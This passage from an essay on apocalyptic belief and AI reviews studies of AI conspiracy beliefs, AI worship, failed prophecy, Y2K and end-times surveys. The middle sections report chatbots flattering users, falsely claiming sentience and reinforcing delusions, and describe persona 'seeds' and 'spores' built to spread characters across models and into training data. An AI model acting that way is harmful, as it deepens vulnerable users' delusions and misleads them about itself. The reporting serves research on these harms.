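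The first study was a survey of 300 Americans. Those who thought AI could operate without human help agreed more with the conspiracy statements (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought its interests matched people's agreed somewhat less (−0.19). Agreement was not clearly related to how intelligent or transparent they thought AI was.

Surveys can't show what causes what, so three experiments followed. Participants read about an invented app that either needed instructions from users or worked alone, and that served either the company behind it or the user. The table gives their average agreement with the conspiracy statements.

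| Experiment | Needs instructions | Works alone | Serves the company | Serves the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Both features mattered every time, though even the most suspicious groups averaged below the midpoint of 4. Americans agreed more than Chinese participants did, which the researchers link to greater worry about privacy.

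The findings call for caution, partly because reading a paragraph about an imaginary shopping app is very different from watching conspiracy videos for years. One of the survey statements was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly. This is partly true in some places, so agreeing with it need not be a sign of conspiracy thinking. The researchers think that both features work by making AI seem a threat to society, but only some of the experiments supported this explanation. They pooled the data to settle the matter, but the signs in the pooled results are reversed, apparently because somebody swapped two labels.

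Still, a typical warning about AI risk describes a system that acts on its own and has goals that differ from ours. In the experiments, those two features made conspiracy theories more believable. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether this result carries over to AI risk warnings, but if it does, an accurate warning could also raise suspicion of secret plots.

### AI as awakening

The hopeful uses draw on ideas much older than chatbots. New Age teachers have long promised an "ascension", in which humanity moves to a higher state of consciousness. In the 1980s Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain* suggested that telecommunications were linking people together like the cells of a single mind. Forecasts of superintelligence fit easily into either idea. Kurzweil's scheme ends with the universe "waking up" as intelligence spreads through its matter, which is already close to New Age language.

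Some of this is idle talk. In November 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan suggested that Jesus might return as an AI, because Jesus had a virgin mother and "what's more virgin than a computer?" According to Bernstein, Rogan added that AI "reads your mind, and it loves you". His suggestion relied only on a resemblance. A fixed reading of Revelation would rule it out, because Christ returns there on a white horse at the head of an army.

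The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a formal church, Way of the Future, in 2015 to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He closed it a few years later and announced a revival in 2023. The church has had far more press coverage than visible religious activity, so it is weak evidence that people want to worship AI in an organized way.

Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, looked for worship of AI in ordinary conversation. They use "GPTheology" to mean treating ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. They searched six Reddit forums, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity, for phrases such as "worship AI", "AI cult" and "pray to AI". After cleaning, they had 2,051 posts and comments. A small language model, Llama 3, then extracted the "religious or spiritual points" from each text, producing 7,857 short statements. A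 clustering program merged similar statements until 29 families of narratives remained. The researchers labeled these by hand with the parts of a religion, such as prophets, rituals and life after death.

Users expressed both hope and fear about AI. Some expected it to preserve their minds after death, and others described simulated conversations with dead relatives as a blessing. On r/Christianity, people discussed whether joining brains to AI could produce the Antichrist. One user joked about always being polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me". Another offered to die for the "AI Goddess", probably also as a joke.

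Chereș and colleagues conclude that new belief systems are developing around AI, but their method supports only a weaker claim. They searched for religious phrases and then told a model to find religious points, so they were bound to get religious statements, and they got nearly four per text. They can't say what share of Reddit users talk this way or how many of them mean it. Some of the religious language comes from critics, such as a user who warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy" as an insult to AI governance. The study does show that people who enjoy AI, fear it or mock it all use religious vocabulary.

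### The spiral groups

The clearest case of a new belief growing up around chatbots began in the spring of 2025. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what Adele Lopez found by reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, and possibly thousands, by hand. Lopez arranged the pattern by month, while warning that individual cases vary in order and timing:

- In April, people who had been using ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, reported that their AI had "awakened" or that a being had emerged in it.
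- By May they were posting manifestos on its behalf. They called themselves and the AI a "dyad", and many of the relationships became romantic.
- In June came projects, such as websites, campaigns for AI rights, and "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a prompt meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a file that preserves one particular character so that a user can revive it later, sometimes on another company's model.
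- By July some accounts carried almost nothing but AI-written text, full of alchemical symbols, much of it about "the Spiral", which stood for unity, self-awareness and endless growth.
- In August activity cooled, probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7. Many users grieved as if for a friend or lover, and a campaign brought the model back within days.

Lopez calls the shared ideology "Spiralism". Its texts describe the Spiral as the singularity, among other things, so a forecast about AI has become a description of something already happening. This partly protects the belief, because an awakening that has already begun can't miss a predicted date.

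Lopez had recorded 115 cases and, in the comments on the post, guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even the high figure would be a tiny fraction of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week by October 2025. Lopez searched only public accounts, so the 115 cases exclude anyone who kept quiet about such an experience. A year later, Pollak and colleagues still knew of no reliable measure of how many people the episode had affected. They saw some coordination within the groups but little order between them.

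### How a chatbot confirms a revelation

People have consulted oracles for thousands of years, and the anthropologist Webb Keane, whom Bernstein interviewed, places chatbots in the same tradition as Delphi, spirit mediums and the I Ching. Chatbots are new in that they supply the oracle's side of the conversation, which the believer or a priest once had to do. Because Lopez found few full transcripts, the following turn-by-turn reconstruction of such an exchange combines Lopez's stages with the psychology that Pollak and colleagues propose.

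A user begins by pasting in a seed, which is a prompt meant to bring out a mystical character, or by asking the chatbot whether it is conscious. A language model produces text that fits what came before it, so a mystical opening makes a mystical reply more likely. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced such a character.

The chatbot's reply now contains a character, which may have a name and thank the user for waking it. The user responds as if to a person, asking what it remembers or wants. The model then continues from text that includes both the character and the user's response, so a character suggested on the first turn is established as fact by the third.

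Pollak and colleagues borrow the idea of "kindling" from the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studied how gods and spirits come to feel real. In charismatic churches, believers start by imagining both sides of a conversation with God, and they practice for months before a voice in their own thoughts seems to be God's. A chatbot provides the other side immediately, at any hour and at any length, which is why Pollak and colleagues call it a "paracosm accelerator" (a paracosm is an elaborate imagined world). The user also talks to it without a pastor or fellow worshippers, who might have noticed that something was wrong.

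Next the user suggests an idea about what it all means, and the chatbot repeats it at greater length and more eloquently, often adding a role for the user. In the spiral groups that role is often "Flamebearer". The chatbot's agreement adds very little evidence, because the user's own words supplied most of the content, but to the user it feels like confirmation from an independent mind. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not help much, since the answer comes from the same conversation.

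Memory features and spores carry the character into the next chat. Eventually the user posts some of the text online and finds strangers whose chatbots also talk of spirals and flames. The strangers were mostly using the same model, and some had pasted in the same seeds, so the similarity is weaker corroboration than it looks. Lopez describes users who were upset because they thought others had stolen their insights. If AI companies collect these posts as training data, later models may produce such material more readily. Lopez found that many of the manifestos explicitly aimed for this.

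### What the chat logs add

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. An AI model then labeled each message. On a sample of 560, the model's labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement. In 21.2 percent, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, and such messages were much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations might encourage these claims, or the claims might keep people talking.

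Two of the cases closely resemble the reconstruction. One user kept a character going across conversations by pasting in a ritual message that the chatbot had written, which was effectively a spore. The chatbot told the user they had "built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Another user discussed the drug DMT and supposed discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet uniting figures from several religions. This case fits Barkun's account of improvisational belief, except that a chatbot helped write the scripture.

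The 19 people were included because they had come to harm, so we can't use their logs to estimate how often such conversations go wrong. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared models under controlled conditions. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a credulous user. The opening messages involved conspiracies about vaccines, UFOs and weather control, as well as signs of mania and invented science. Two research assistants graded every reply for flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions, harmful advice, and helpful behavior such as pushing back.

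In the chat window, GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as ChatGPT-5, though ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. The researchers also tested the models through the interface programmers use, where GPT-4o did nearly twice as badly as in the chat window. When they repeated a test there two months later, the behavior had completely reversed. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, and companies have since replaced both models. But the comparison shows that how readily a chatbot confirms a revelation depends partly on its maker's decisions, and that this can change without users being told.

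### Friend, parasite or mirror

Lopez's account so far is observation, or close to it, but the word "parasitic" in the title is interpretation. Lopez thinks the character drives the process more than the user does, because very different people ended up posting about the same themes and starting projects unlike anything they had done before. The characters could, in Lopez's view, be friends with understandable wishes, parasites that spread by feeding people's delusions, or the first steps of a hostile takeover. Lopez considers mostly unplanned parasitism the most likely, but does not treat the three as mutually exclusive.

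Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that the chatbot reflects and amplifies the user's half-formed ideas, so the impulse is still human. Another pointed out that people who sincerely believe they have met a suffering mind would naturally campaign for it. This reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and leaving out what Christians believe. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, asked what the comparison with parasites predicts, since people had mostly used it to describe.

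The mirror explanation is incomplete, because a pure mirror would return different themes to different people. The models also have tendencies of their own, and some drift toward spiritual themes when developers leave two copies talking to each other, as Pollak and colleagues note. A shared tendency in the models, plus seeds passed from user to user, can explain why strangers converged on spirals. This explanation doesn't require the characters to want anything, though it doesn't prove that they don't. Shanahan, Pollak and Morrin all have some tie to the industry, as Shanahan works for Google's parent company and the other two have had research funding from OpenAI.

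One commenter reported setting out to study AI characters and falling into what felt like a trance from April to late June 2025, with grandiose delusions, little appetite and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to the brain. Another reader replied that this was textbook mania and urged the commenter to see a psychologist. Lopez also thinks "mania" is closer to the typical case than "psychosis", which Lopez considers the exception among spiral users, and regards many of the cases as harmless.

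The other users' beliefs are harder to find out. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how people online talk about AI as a god, including those who feel "blessed by the algorithm", but that work predates the spiral groups. There seems to be no peer-reviewed fieldwork yet on those groups, on anthroposophists who connect AI with Ahriman, or on Joe Allen's audience. The best available account of what spiral users expect is a reply to a critic in which Lopez paraphrases their mood as "a new era is dawning and we're special" for being early. This resembles a millenarian movement's belief in a sudden change and a chosen group, but the wording is an outsider's.

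## What happens when predicted dates pass

The spiral groups protected their belief by saying that the awakening had already begun. A group that names a day gives up that protection, because anyone can see whether the event happened. Most of the evidence since 1954 is against the best-known account, in which believers preach harder after their date passes. That account rests largely on one small group from that year.

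### The classic study

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburbs, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 the messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would collect the faithful beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group along with paid observers, all posing as believers. The psychologists published their study, *When Prophecy Fails*, in 1956.

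Their explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy and then sees it fail can't undo the event, and dropping the belief means admitting that the sacrifice was for nothing. It is easier to find a reason why the prophecy was right after all. The reason is more convincing if other people accept it, so the believer goes out to recruit them. The psychologists expected this only under five conditions:

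- The believer holds the belief with deep conviction and acts on it.
- The believer has made commitments that are hard to undo.
- The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
- Events do refute it, and the believer recognizes this.
- The believer has the support of other believers afterwards.

Charles Laughead, Martin's most important follower, met the second condition. He was a physician at Michigan State University and lost his job there shortly before the date because he kept promoting the prophecy. In the book's account, the saucers did not come, and early on December 21 Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been avoiding reporters now phoned them with the news.

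Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with the researchers' notes, which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed. The notes show that the group was recruiting well before the predicted date. Laughead had sent warnings to editors, and a UFO magazine printed one in September 1954. On December 18 Riecken himself wrote that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing". If the group was already preaching, its calls to the press after the prophecy failed are poor evidence that the failure led it to start.

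The researchers also helped cause the events they reported. Martin had told Riecken that he was God's favorite son, and Riecken thought he could have taken over the movement. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't afford to doubt. His answer sounds like dissonance theory, but he gave it to comfort a man who was only pretending to waver. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin began writing the message that called off the flood.

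Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the psychologists deliberately misled their readers. The evidence on the early preaching and Riecken's interference is strong because it comes from the researchers themselves. The claim that belief simply died is weaker. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts both remarks as backing down, but they could also be attempts to save the prophecy by making it spiritual. Martin kept channeling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, although the 24 volumes of teachings her followers compiled never defend the 1954 prediction. Laboratory experiments have tested Festinger's wider theory separately, so it doesn't depend on this group.

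### What other groups did

Other researchers looked for the burst of preaching and mostly did not find it. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) describes a study by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden of an American Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 members entered fallout shelters on July 4 and stayed underground for 42 days. When they came out, they assured each other that their faith was stronger, but they made no extra effort to convert anyone, although reporters were there to listen.

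Joseph Zygmunt, a sociologist, had proposed that groups set a new date, blame something for the delay, or claim that the prophecy came true. Melton thinks most groups end up with the third. The cases that Melton and Kelly describe suggest a slightly longer list:

- A new date. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ's return in 1843 and then moved it twice, ending with October 22, 1844. Miller confessed his error, but some followers chose later dates, such as 1854. Fewer people accepted each new one.
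- Spiritual fulfillment. Hiram Edson, one of Miller's followers, decided that on October 22 Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven instead of coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists descend from the people who agreed. New Age believers have done the same. The Universal Link, a network of mediums, expected a revelation through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967, and a year later one member reported a great outpouring of cosmic energy that few people had understood.
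- A corrected reading. The shelter group went back to its leader's recorded prophecies and found that none had actually predicted an imminent attack. Members decided that God had been testing their faith.
- Blame. On the night the saucers failed to come, Martin spoke of black beasts that would "go to any length" to break up groups like hers.
- An averted disaster. In Martin's later message the flood was real, and the believers themselves had prevented it.
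- Departure. Some of Martin's followers drifted away before the last deadline. One of them, whom the psychologists call Manya, went for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back.

Groups that survive a failed prediction tend to learn not to name another date. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814, at age 64, that she would bear a divine child called Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, but no child came, and she soon died. A follower, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most believers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost all credibility when he didn't. The believers turned to John Wroe, who told them the wait would last indefinitely. Pensiero's church says AI news is only "setting the stage", which, much like Wroe's message, gives no date that could prove wrong.

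Scholars disagree about how often groups survive a failed prediction. Melton argues that times of testing usually strengthen them. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly objects that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than dead ones, and that even the published cases more often end with the group dying out. By Kelly's count, two of the five groups that Melton used as examples of survival fell apart at once, another lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Melton and Kelly disagree partly because Melton counts a movement as alive if its wider beliefs continue, while Kelly asks whether anyone still defends the particular prediction.

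Failed predictions seem to harm even the groups that survive them. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) followed a breakaway Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on April 29, 1980, expecting a third of humanity to die within the first hour. According to Kelly, an earlier study of the sect found that the failure reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. The Jehovah's Witnesses are still a large movement after expectations for 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975, but two studies that Kelly cites found that failed dates hurt their recruitment. *How Prophecy Succeeds*, a journal article, attributes their changing dates mostly to new interpretations of biblical chronology, as believers themselves would.

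Kelly finds that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failed prediction than groups that rely on one person's revelations. If this holds, a missed AI date would do little harm to a church that reads AI into the Book of Revelation, but much more to a group whose only authority is a chatbot's messages.

### Y2K: a technical forecast that preachers took up

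Y2K, the year 2000 computer problem, is the closest precedent for what end-time teachers are doing with AI. Engineers predicted the problem for an exact date, and preachers gave the forecast a place in prophecy.

The Y2K bug arose because early programmers saved scarce storage by recording years with two digits, so that 1950 became 50. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1950 would correctly get 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000 it would get 00 − 50 = −50, and might then reject the record, print nonsense or stop. Some errors appeared before 2000. According to Religion News Service's *Christian conservatives reconsider Y2K disaster warnings* (1999), owners of 2000-model cars in Maine received papers calling the cars "horseless carriages", the state's term for vehicles from before 1916. Nobody knew how many such errors remained in banks, power stations and telephone networks, or whether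 one failure would cause others.

Prophecy teachers interpreted that uncertainty through the Bible. Christianity Today's *The Coming Secular Apocalypse* (1999) reported a sermon in which the Baptist televangelist Jerry Falwell suggested that God might be preparing to "jam our communications" as a judgment. He added that "many sources" were calling January 1, 2000 a fateful day. Religion Watch (1998) quoted Mark Andrews, the founder of a group called Prep 2000, who thought events matched "perfectly" with the Bible's prophecy of economic collapse and a one-world government. The book *Y2K=666* used the verse about buying and selling in Revelation 13 to link the bug to global banking and bar codes. Teachers now apply the same verse to AI.

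Other Christians took the same forecast as a reason to help their neighbors. Tapia (2000), in *Y2K*, distinguishes these two readings and cites Shaunti Feldhahn, a former Federal Reserve analyst, as an example of the second. Feldhahn, whose book sold about 250,000 copies, ran Joseph Project 2000, which urged churches to store food and water to share. The broadcaster James Dobson gave each of his 1,300 employees $500 to prepare. So expecting disaster did not always lead to hoarding, though preachers and publishers also encouraged families to stock up on food, water and even weapons.

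Some people wanted the forecast to be true. Gary North, whose website was by then among the most visited on Y2K, wrote that "Y2K is our deliverance" because it would destroy national governments. Tapia puts North among the people who thought Y2K might hasten the Second Coming, but North was a postmillennialist, and the quoted passage is about politics. J. D. Belanger, the editor of *Countryside*, a magazine that survivalists read, admitted fearing that Y2K would "turn out to be a dud".

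*Y2K, The Apocalypse, and Evangelical Christianity* (McMinn, 2001) identifies five ways in which Protestants connected end-time belief to Y2K, and three strategies that churches adopted as a result. For *Techno-Armageddon* (2002), Tapia analyzed Christian periodicals from 1999 and interviewed members of one Christian subculture in the summer of 1999 and in January 2000. Studies of failed prophecy need interviews from both before and after the predicted date, but few have had them. Research like McMinn's and Tapia's can show how belief shaped behavior, but not how many Americans expected the end.

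### Why the date passed quietly

Many of the teachers had backed away from their predictions before the date arrived. Michael Hyatt, a Christian publishing executive, had written that it was "downright impossible" for Y2K to cause anything less than major disruption. By October 1999 he called himself "a Y2K agnostic", though his website still sold a year's food for four people for $3,395. Richard Landes, a historian of millennial movements, attributed such changes of tone to a growing worry that the warnings themselves would cause a panic. The radio host Hank Hanegraaff spent hours on air attacking the warnings, and feared that Christians who had changed their lives because of them would also lose faith in the resurrection.

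Very little broke on January 1, 2000. Christianity Today cited an Associated Press figure that Americans had spent $100 billion on repairs, and listed some of the errors that still occurred: a radiation alarm system at a Japanese nuclear plant was out for 17 hours, heating failed in 900 South Korean apartments, and Italian courthouse computers got prisoners' release dates wrong by a century.

Y2K may have passed quietly because the repairs worked or because there was never much to repair. The best evidence for little to repair comes from Russia and China, where American officials had warned that failures could be severe but serious breakdowns did not occur either. Those countries depended less on computers, though, and could fix some faults after they appeared. The Christian Century's *Apocalypse not* raised the possibility that it was "some of both", which seems most likely. The errors that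 did occur show that the fault was real, and their mildness suggests that many of the repairs prevented a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

The lack of major failures on the night of Y2K couldn't show whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated, since either would have led to a quiet night. *Y2K Again?*, from the American prophecy ministry Koinonia House, joked that the *Titanic* reaching New York safely would not have proved that it carried enough lifeboats. The joke is fair, but the same reasoning can defend any warning, including one that was foolish from the start. Judging the Y2K warning requires examining the software to find out what would have happened without the repairs.

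Believers gave most of the explanations in the earlier list. Hyatt thought it "too early to declare victory" because corrupted data might spread between systems for months. The Christian Century, drawing on a reporter's tour of Y2K websites, found that many followers were recalculating the timetable and some were bitter about having taken the advice. North and another Y2K writer, Ed Yourdon, apologized hesitantly. Feldhahn credited both prayer and the repairs with averting a crisis. Her claim has the same form as Martin's message about the flood, except that other people could inspect the invoices and altered code from the repairs.

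In *Confronting the Failed Failure*, Cowan (2003) studied dispensationalists who had made Y2K part of prophecy. Their responses ranged from denying that it had ever been a problem to declaring that it had happened exactly as predicted. Cowan found that the central principles of dispensationalism held firm in every type of response.

### Who pays for an expired forecast

Cowan's finding suggests that when the date of an absorbed forecast passes without the predicted event, the failure discredits the scientists who made the forecast more than the prophecy that used it. A teacher who treats a forecast as a sign can drop it and keep the prophecy, just as earlier teachers replaced one candidate for Antichrist with another. The scientists have no older text to fall back on, because the forecast itself was their claim.

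The evidence on the scientists' side comes mainly from Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now?* (2021), a study of climate catastrophe forecasts. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), their university's summary, reports that they collected 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of these had passed their dates without the predicted catastrophe. About 43 percent of the forecasts didn't mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of theirs and non-scientists in fewer than half, but the forecasts that left it out were easier to find online, so the public tended to see the least careful ones first.

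The summary adds that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out", since the average forecast was for 22 years ahead if made before 2000 and 21 years ahead if made afterwards. But only 11 of the 79 forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired by 2020. More than half of the later forecasts must therefore have been for dates 20 years away or less, and some very distant dates must have raised the average.

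The count also mixes predictions of catastrophe with deadlines for preventing it. Rode and Fischbeck name Prince Charles as a repeat offender, but his best-known warning, in 2009, was that the world had 96 months to avert an irretrievable collapse. If that deadline passes without a visible collapse, he may have been wrong, or the damage may have become unavoidable but not yet obvious. Few listeners would notice the distinction, so a badly worded deadline can damage trust even if the science behind it is sound.

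Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in the science, and Fischbeck compares the pattern to the boy who cried wolf. This is plausible, but counts of forecasts and search results can't show whether people trusted scientists less after a date passed. Some of the forecasters, including a prince, were not scientists, and it isn't clear that the public would blame climatology for their mistakes.

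Y2K fits the general claim poorly. In January 2000, Christianity Today reported hostility toward the Christian authors who had issued warnings, some of whom received hate mail. In *Not Left Behind*, the pastor of Tenth Presbyterian Church in Philadelphia told the congregation that the Christian excitement over the millennium was an embarrassment. The programmers may have lost credibility too, since many people remember Y2K as a false alarm, but The Christian Century expressed admiration for what they had achieved and hope for a similar effort on global warming.

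There is therefore fairly good evidence that a Bible-based scheme can outlive a forecast it has absorbed, though individual teachers may suffer when the forecast fails. It is only a reasonable guess that scientists lose more trust than preachers do. Testing this would require asking the same people, before and after a date passes, how much they trust both the forecasters and the preachers, which none of these studies did.

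AI forecasts will provide such dates. The Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2036 at just over ten percent, so humanity's survival past that date would be weak evidence against the estimate. But someone who heard the forecast in a sermon, without the number, might well conclude that the scientists had been wrong. A preacher who had called AI only a sign of the times would have no failed prediction to explain.

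## How end-of-world beliefs change what people do about risk

Most people who expect the end of the world never name a date, so no passing deadline will test their belief. It could still affect how they respond to dangers. Someone might ignore a warning about AI because they believe God is in control, or take it more seriously than other people because the end already seems close.

### How many people expect the end

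Estimates of end-times belief depend heavily on the wording of the question. In April 2022, 39 percent of 10,156 American adults told the Pew Research Center that we are living in the end times. The figure was 76 percent among Protestants in historically Black churches, 63 percent among evangelicals, 27 percent among Catholics and 23 percent among people with no religion. But 10 percent of all adults thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime. Many people seem to use "the end times" to name an era and don't expect to see the end themselves.

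Pew also asked what would come before Jesus's return. Among American evangelicals, 44 percent shared Pensiero's premillennial view that the world would get worse first, and 45 percent said it was impossible to know.

A newer poll, Verasight's *Just over half believe the final battle between good and evil is here* (2026), found that 52 percent of 1,000 adults agreed that "the final battle between good and evil is upon us" and that we must stand in the armor of God. The statement combines two claims, and the second uses a biblical metaphor that many churchgoers would endorse whether or not they believe the end is near. The gap between this result and Pew's 39 percent therefore doesn't show that end-times belief is spreading.

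Pew found end-times belief more common among Republicans than Democrats, but fear of AI follows a different political pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. End-times belief therefore probably explains little of the recent growth in worry about AI.

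### Five dimensions of belief

The most detailed evidence on how these beliefs relate to risk comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the four psychologists thought that earlier researchers had asked too narrow a question, usually just whether people believed the end was near. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a 25-item questionnaire. It measures five things:

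- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human cause, or whether human actions will bring it about
- divine cause, or whether God or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence the person feels they have over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

Belief in a human cause and belief in a divine cause get separate scores, so someone who thinks God will let humanity destroy itself with nuclear weapons could score high on both.

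For the main study, the researchers surveyed 1,409 American adults in mid-2025, after publicly registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Because the researchers recruited for religious variety, this figure is a rougher guide to the country as a whole than Pew's figures.

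People also mean different things by "the end". Billet told DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization, the destruction of the planet, or a transformation that leads to utopia. Estimates of p(doom) have the same ambiguity.

Muslims had the highest average scores across the five dimensions. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals scored highest on believing that the end is near, that God will cause it and that it will turn out well. Nonreligious people scored lowest on the first two beliefs. But the groups scored similarly on whether humans will cause the end, and most participants, religious or not, thought people would play some part in humanity's fate. People who hear sermons that leave everything to God may therefore be less fatalistic than those sermons suggest.

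### What the beliefs went with

Each participant considered one randomly assigned category of global risk from a World Economic Forum list of five: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental, geopolitical, societal (such as a pandemic) and technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they were willing to tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The three extreme actions were spending 10 percent of US gross domestic product on the problem (roughly $3 trillion a year), imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

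People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action, which suggests that they had not stopped caring about the future. People who blamed humans for the coming end also saw the risks as more severe, and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a release from Billet's former department, reports that they were more supportive of extreme action. People who believed in a divine cause were less supportive of extreme action. People who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic measures.

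People who saw the end of the world as welcome tolerated more risk, which is easy to understand, but they also showed more support for extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for the result. The particular actions listed might explain it. Someone who looks forward to a perfect world after this one may find overthrowing the whole social order attractive in itself, whatever it would do about pandemics. This is only a guess, but analyzing the three actions separately would help to test it, since spending a tenth of GDP has no such appeal.

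The list may also make people who expect a divine end look more passive than they are. A Christian who associates the Antichrist with an all-powerful government has a religious reason to reject martial law, but might still want companies to test AI models before releasing them.

According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 percent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These are substantial shares for a study of attitudes, although other factors account for most of the variation. Political conservatism accounted for under 6 percent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, not in responses to risk, so StudyFinds' comparison of that figure with the other two doesn't work.

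All of these results are correlations. A gloomy person might expect the end soon and also rate every risk as severe, without either opinion causing the other. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, but other factors they didn't measure could explain it.

The evidence on AI is thinner. Only about a fifth of the sample, about 280 people, answered questions about technological risks, and AI was one example in that category, alongside disinformation. Applying the results to AI assumes that people respond to it much as they do to other global risks. That is plausible, but someone who believes Revelation foretells AI may well treat it differently from a debt crisis.

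### Two invented believers

Ruth and Alan are invented people who illustrate how the five dimensions combine. Ruth attends a church much like Pensiero's. Alan is not religious and thinks AI will probably kill everyone.

| Dimension | Ruth | Alan | What a high score went with in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness | Within her lifetime | Within his lifetime | Risks seem more severe; more support for extreme action |
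| Human cause | Low: people only set the stage | High: companies will build an AI they can't control | Risks seem more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Divine cause | High | None | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | Low: she can only be ready | Fairly high: he thinks campaigning helps | More support for extreme action |
| Good outcome | High: Christ's kingdom follows | None: nobody survives | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

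Alan is the simpler case. His beliefs about timing, cause and control all suggest that he would support drastic measures against AI. But he expects a bad end, and people who expected one supported extreme action less.

Ruth's beliefs that the end is near and will be happy were associated with more support for extreme action, while her scores on the other three dimensions were associated with less. Whether she would support it more or less than the average person depends on how strong each association is.

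But Ruth probably does care about the risk. Like Alan, she thinks the end is close, and people who think so tend to rate global risks as severe. She might agree with nearly all of a warning about AI and still oppose the remedy. Frightening her further would not help, because she is already afraid.

The research also doesn't show that persuading Ruth to blame AI companies would make her like Alan, because it compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone whose beliefs changed.

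### Religion and climate change

Climate change is a useful comparison because researchers have spent longer studying how religion affects people's response to it. The best-known study of end-times belief is *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (2013), by the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce. Using a national survey, they found that belief in the Second Coming reduced the probability that an American would strongly support government action on climate change by about 12 percent, after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. They explained this by the "shadow of the future", a game theory term for the weight people give to later consequences. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to pay now for a benefit in fifty years.

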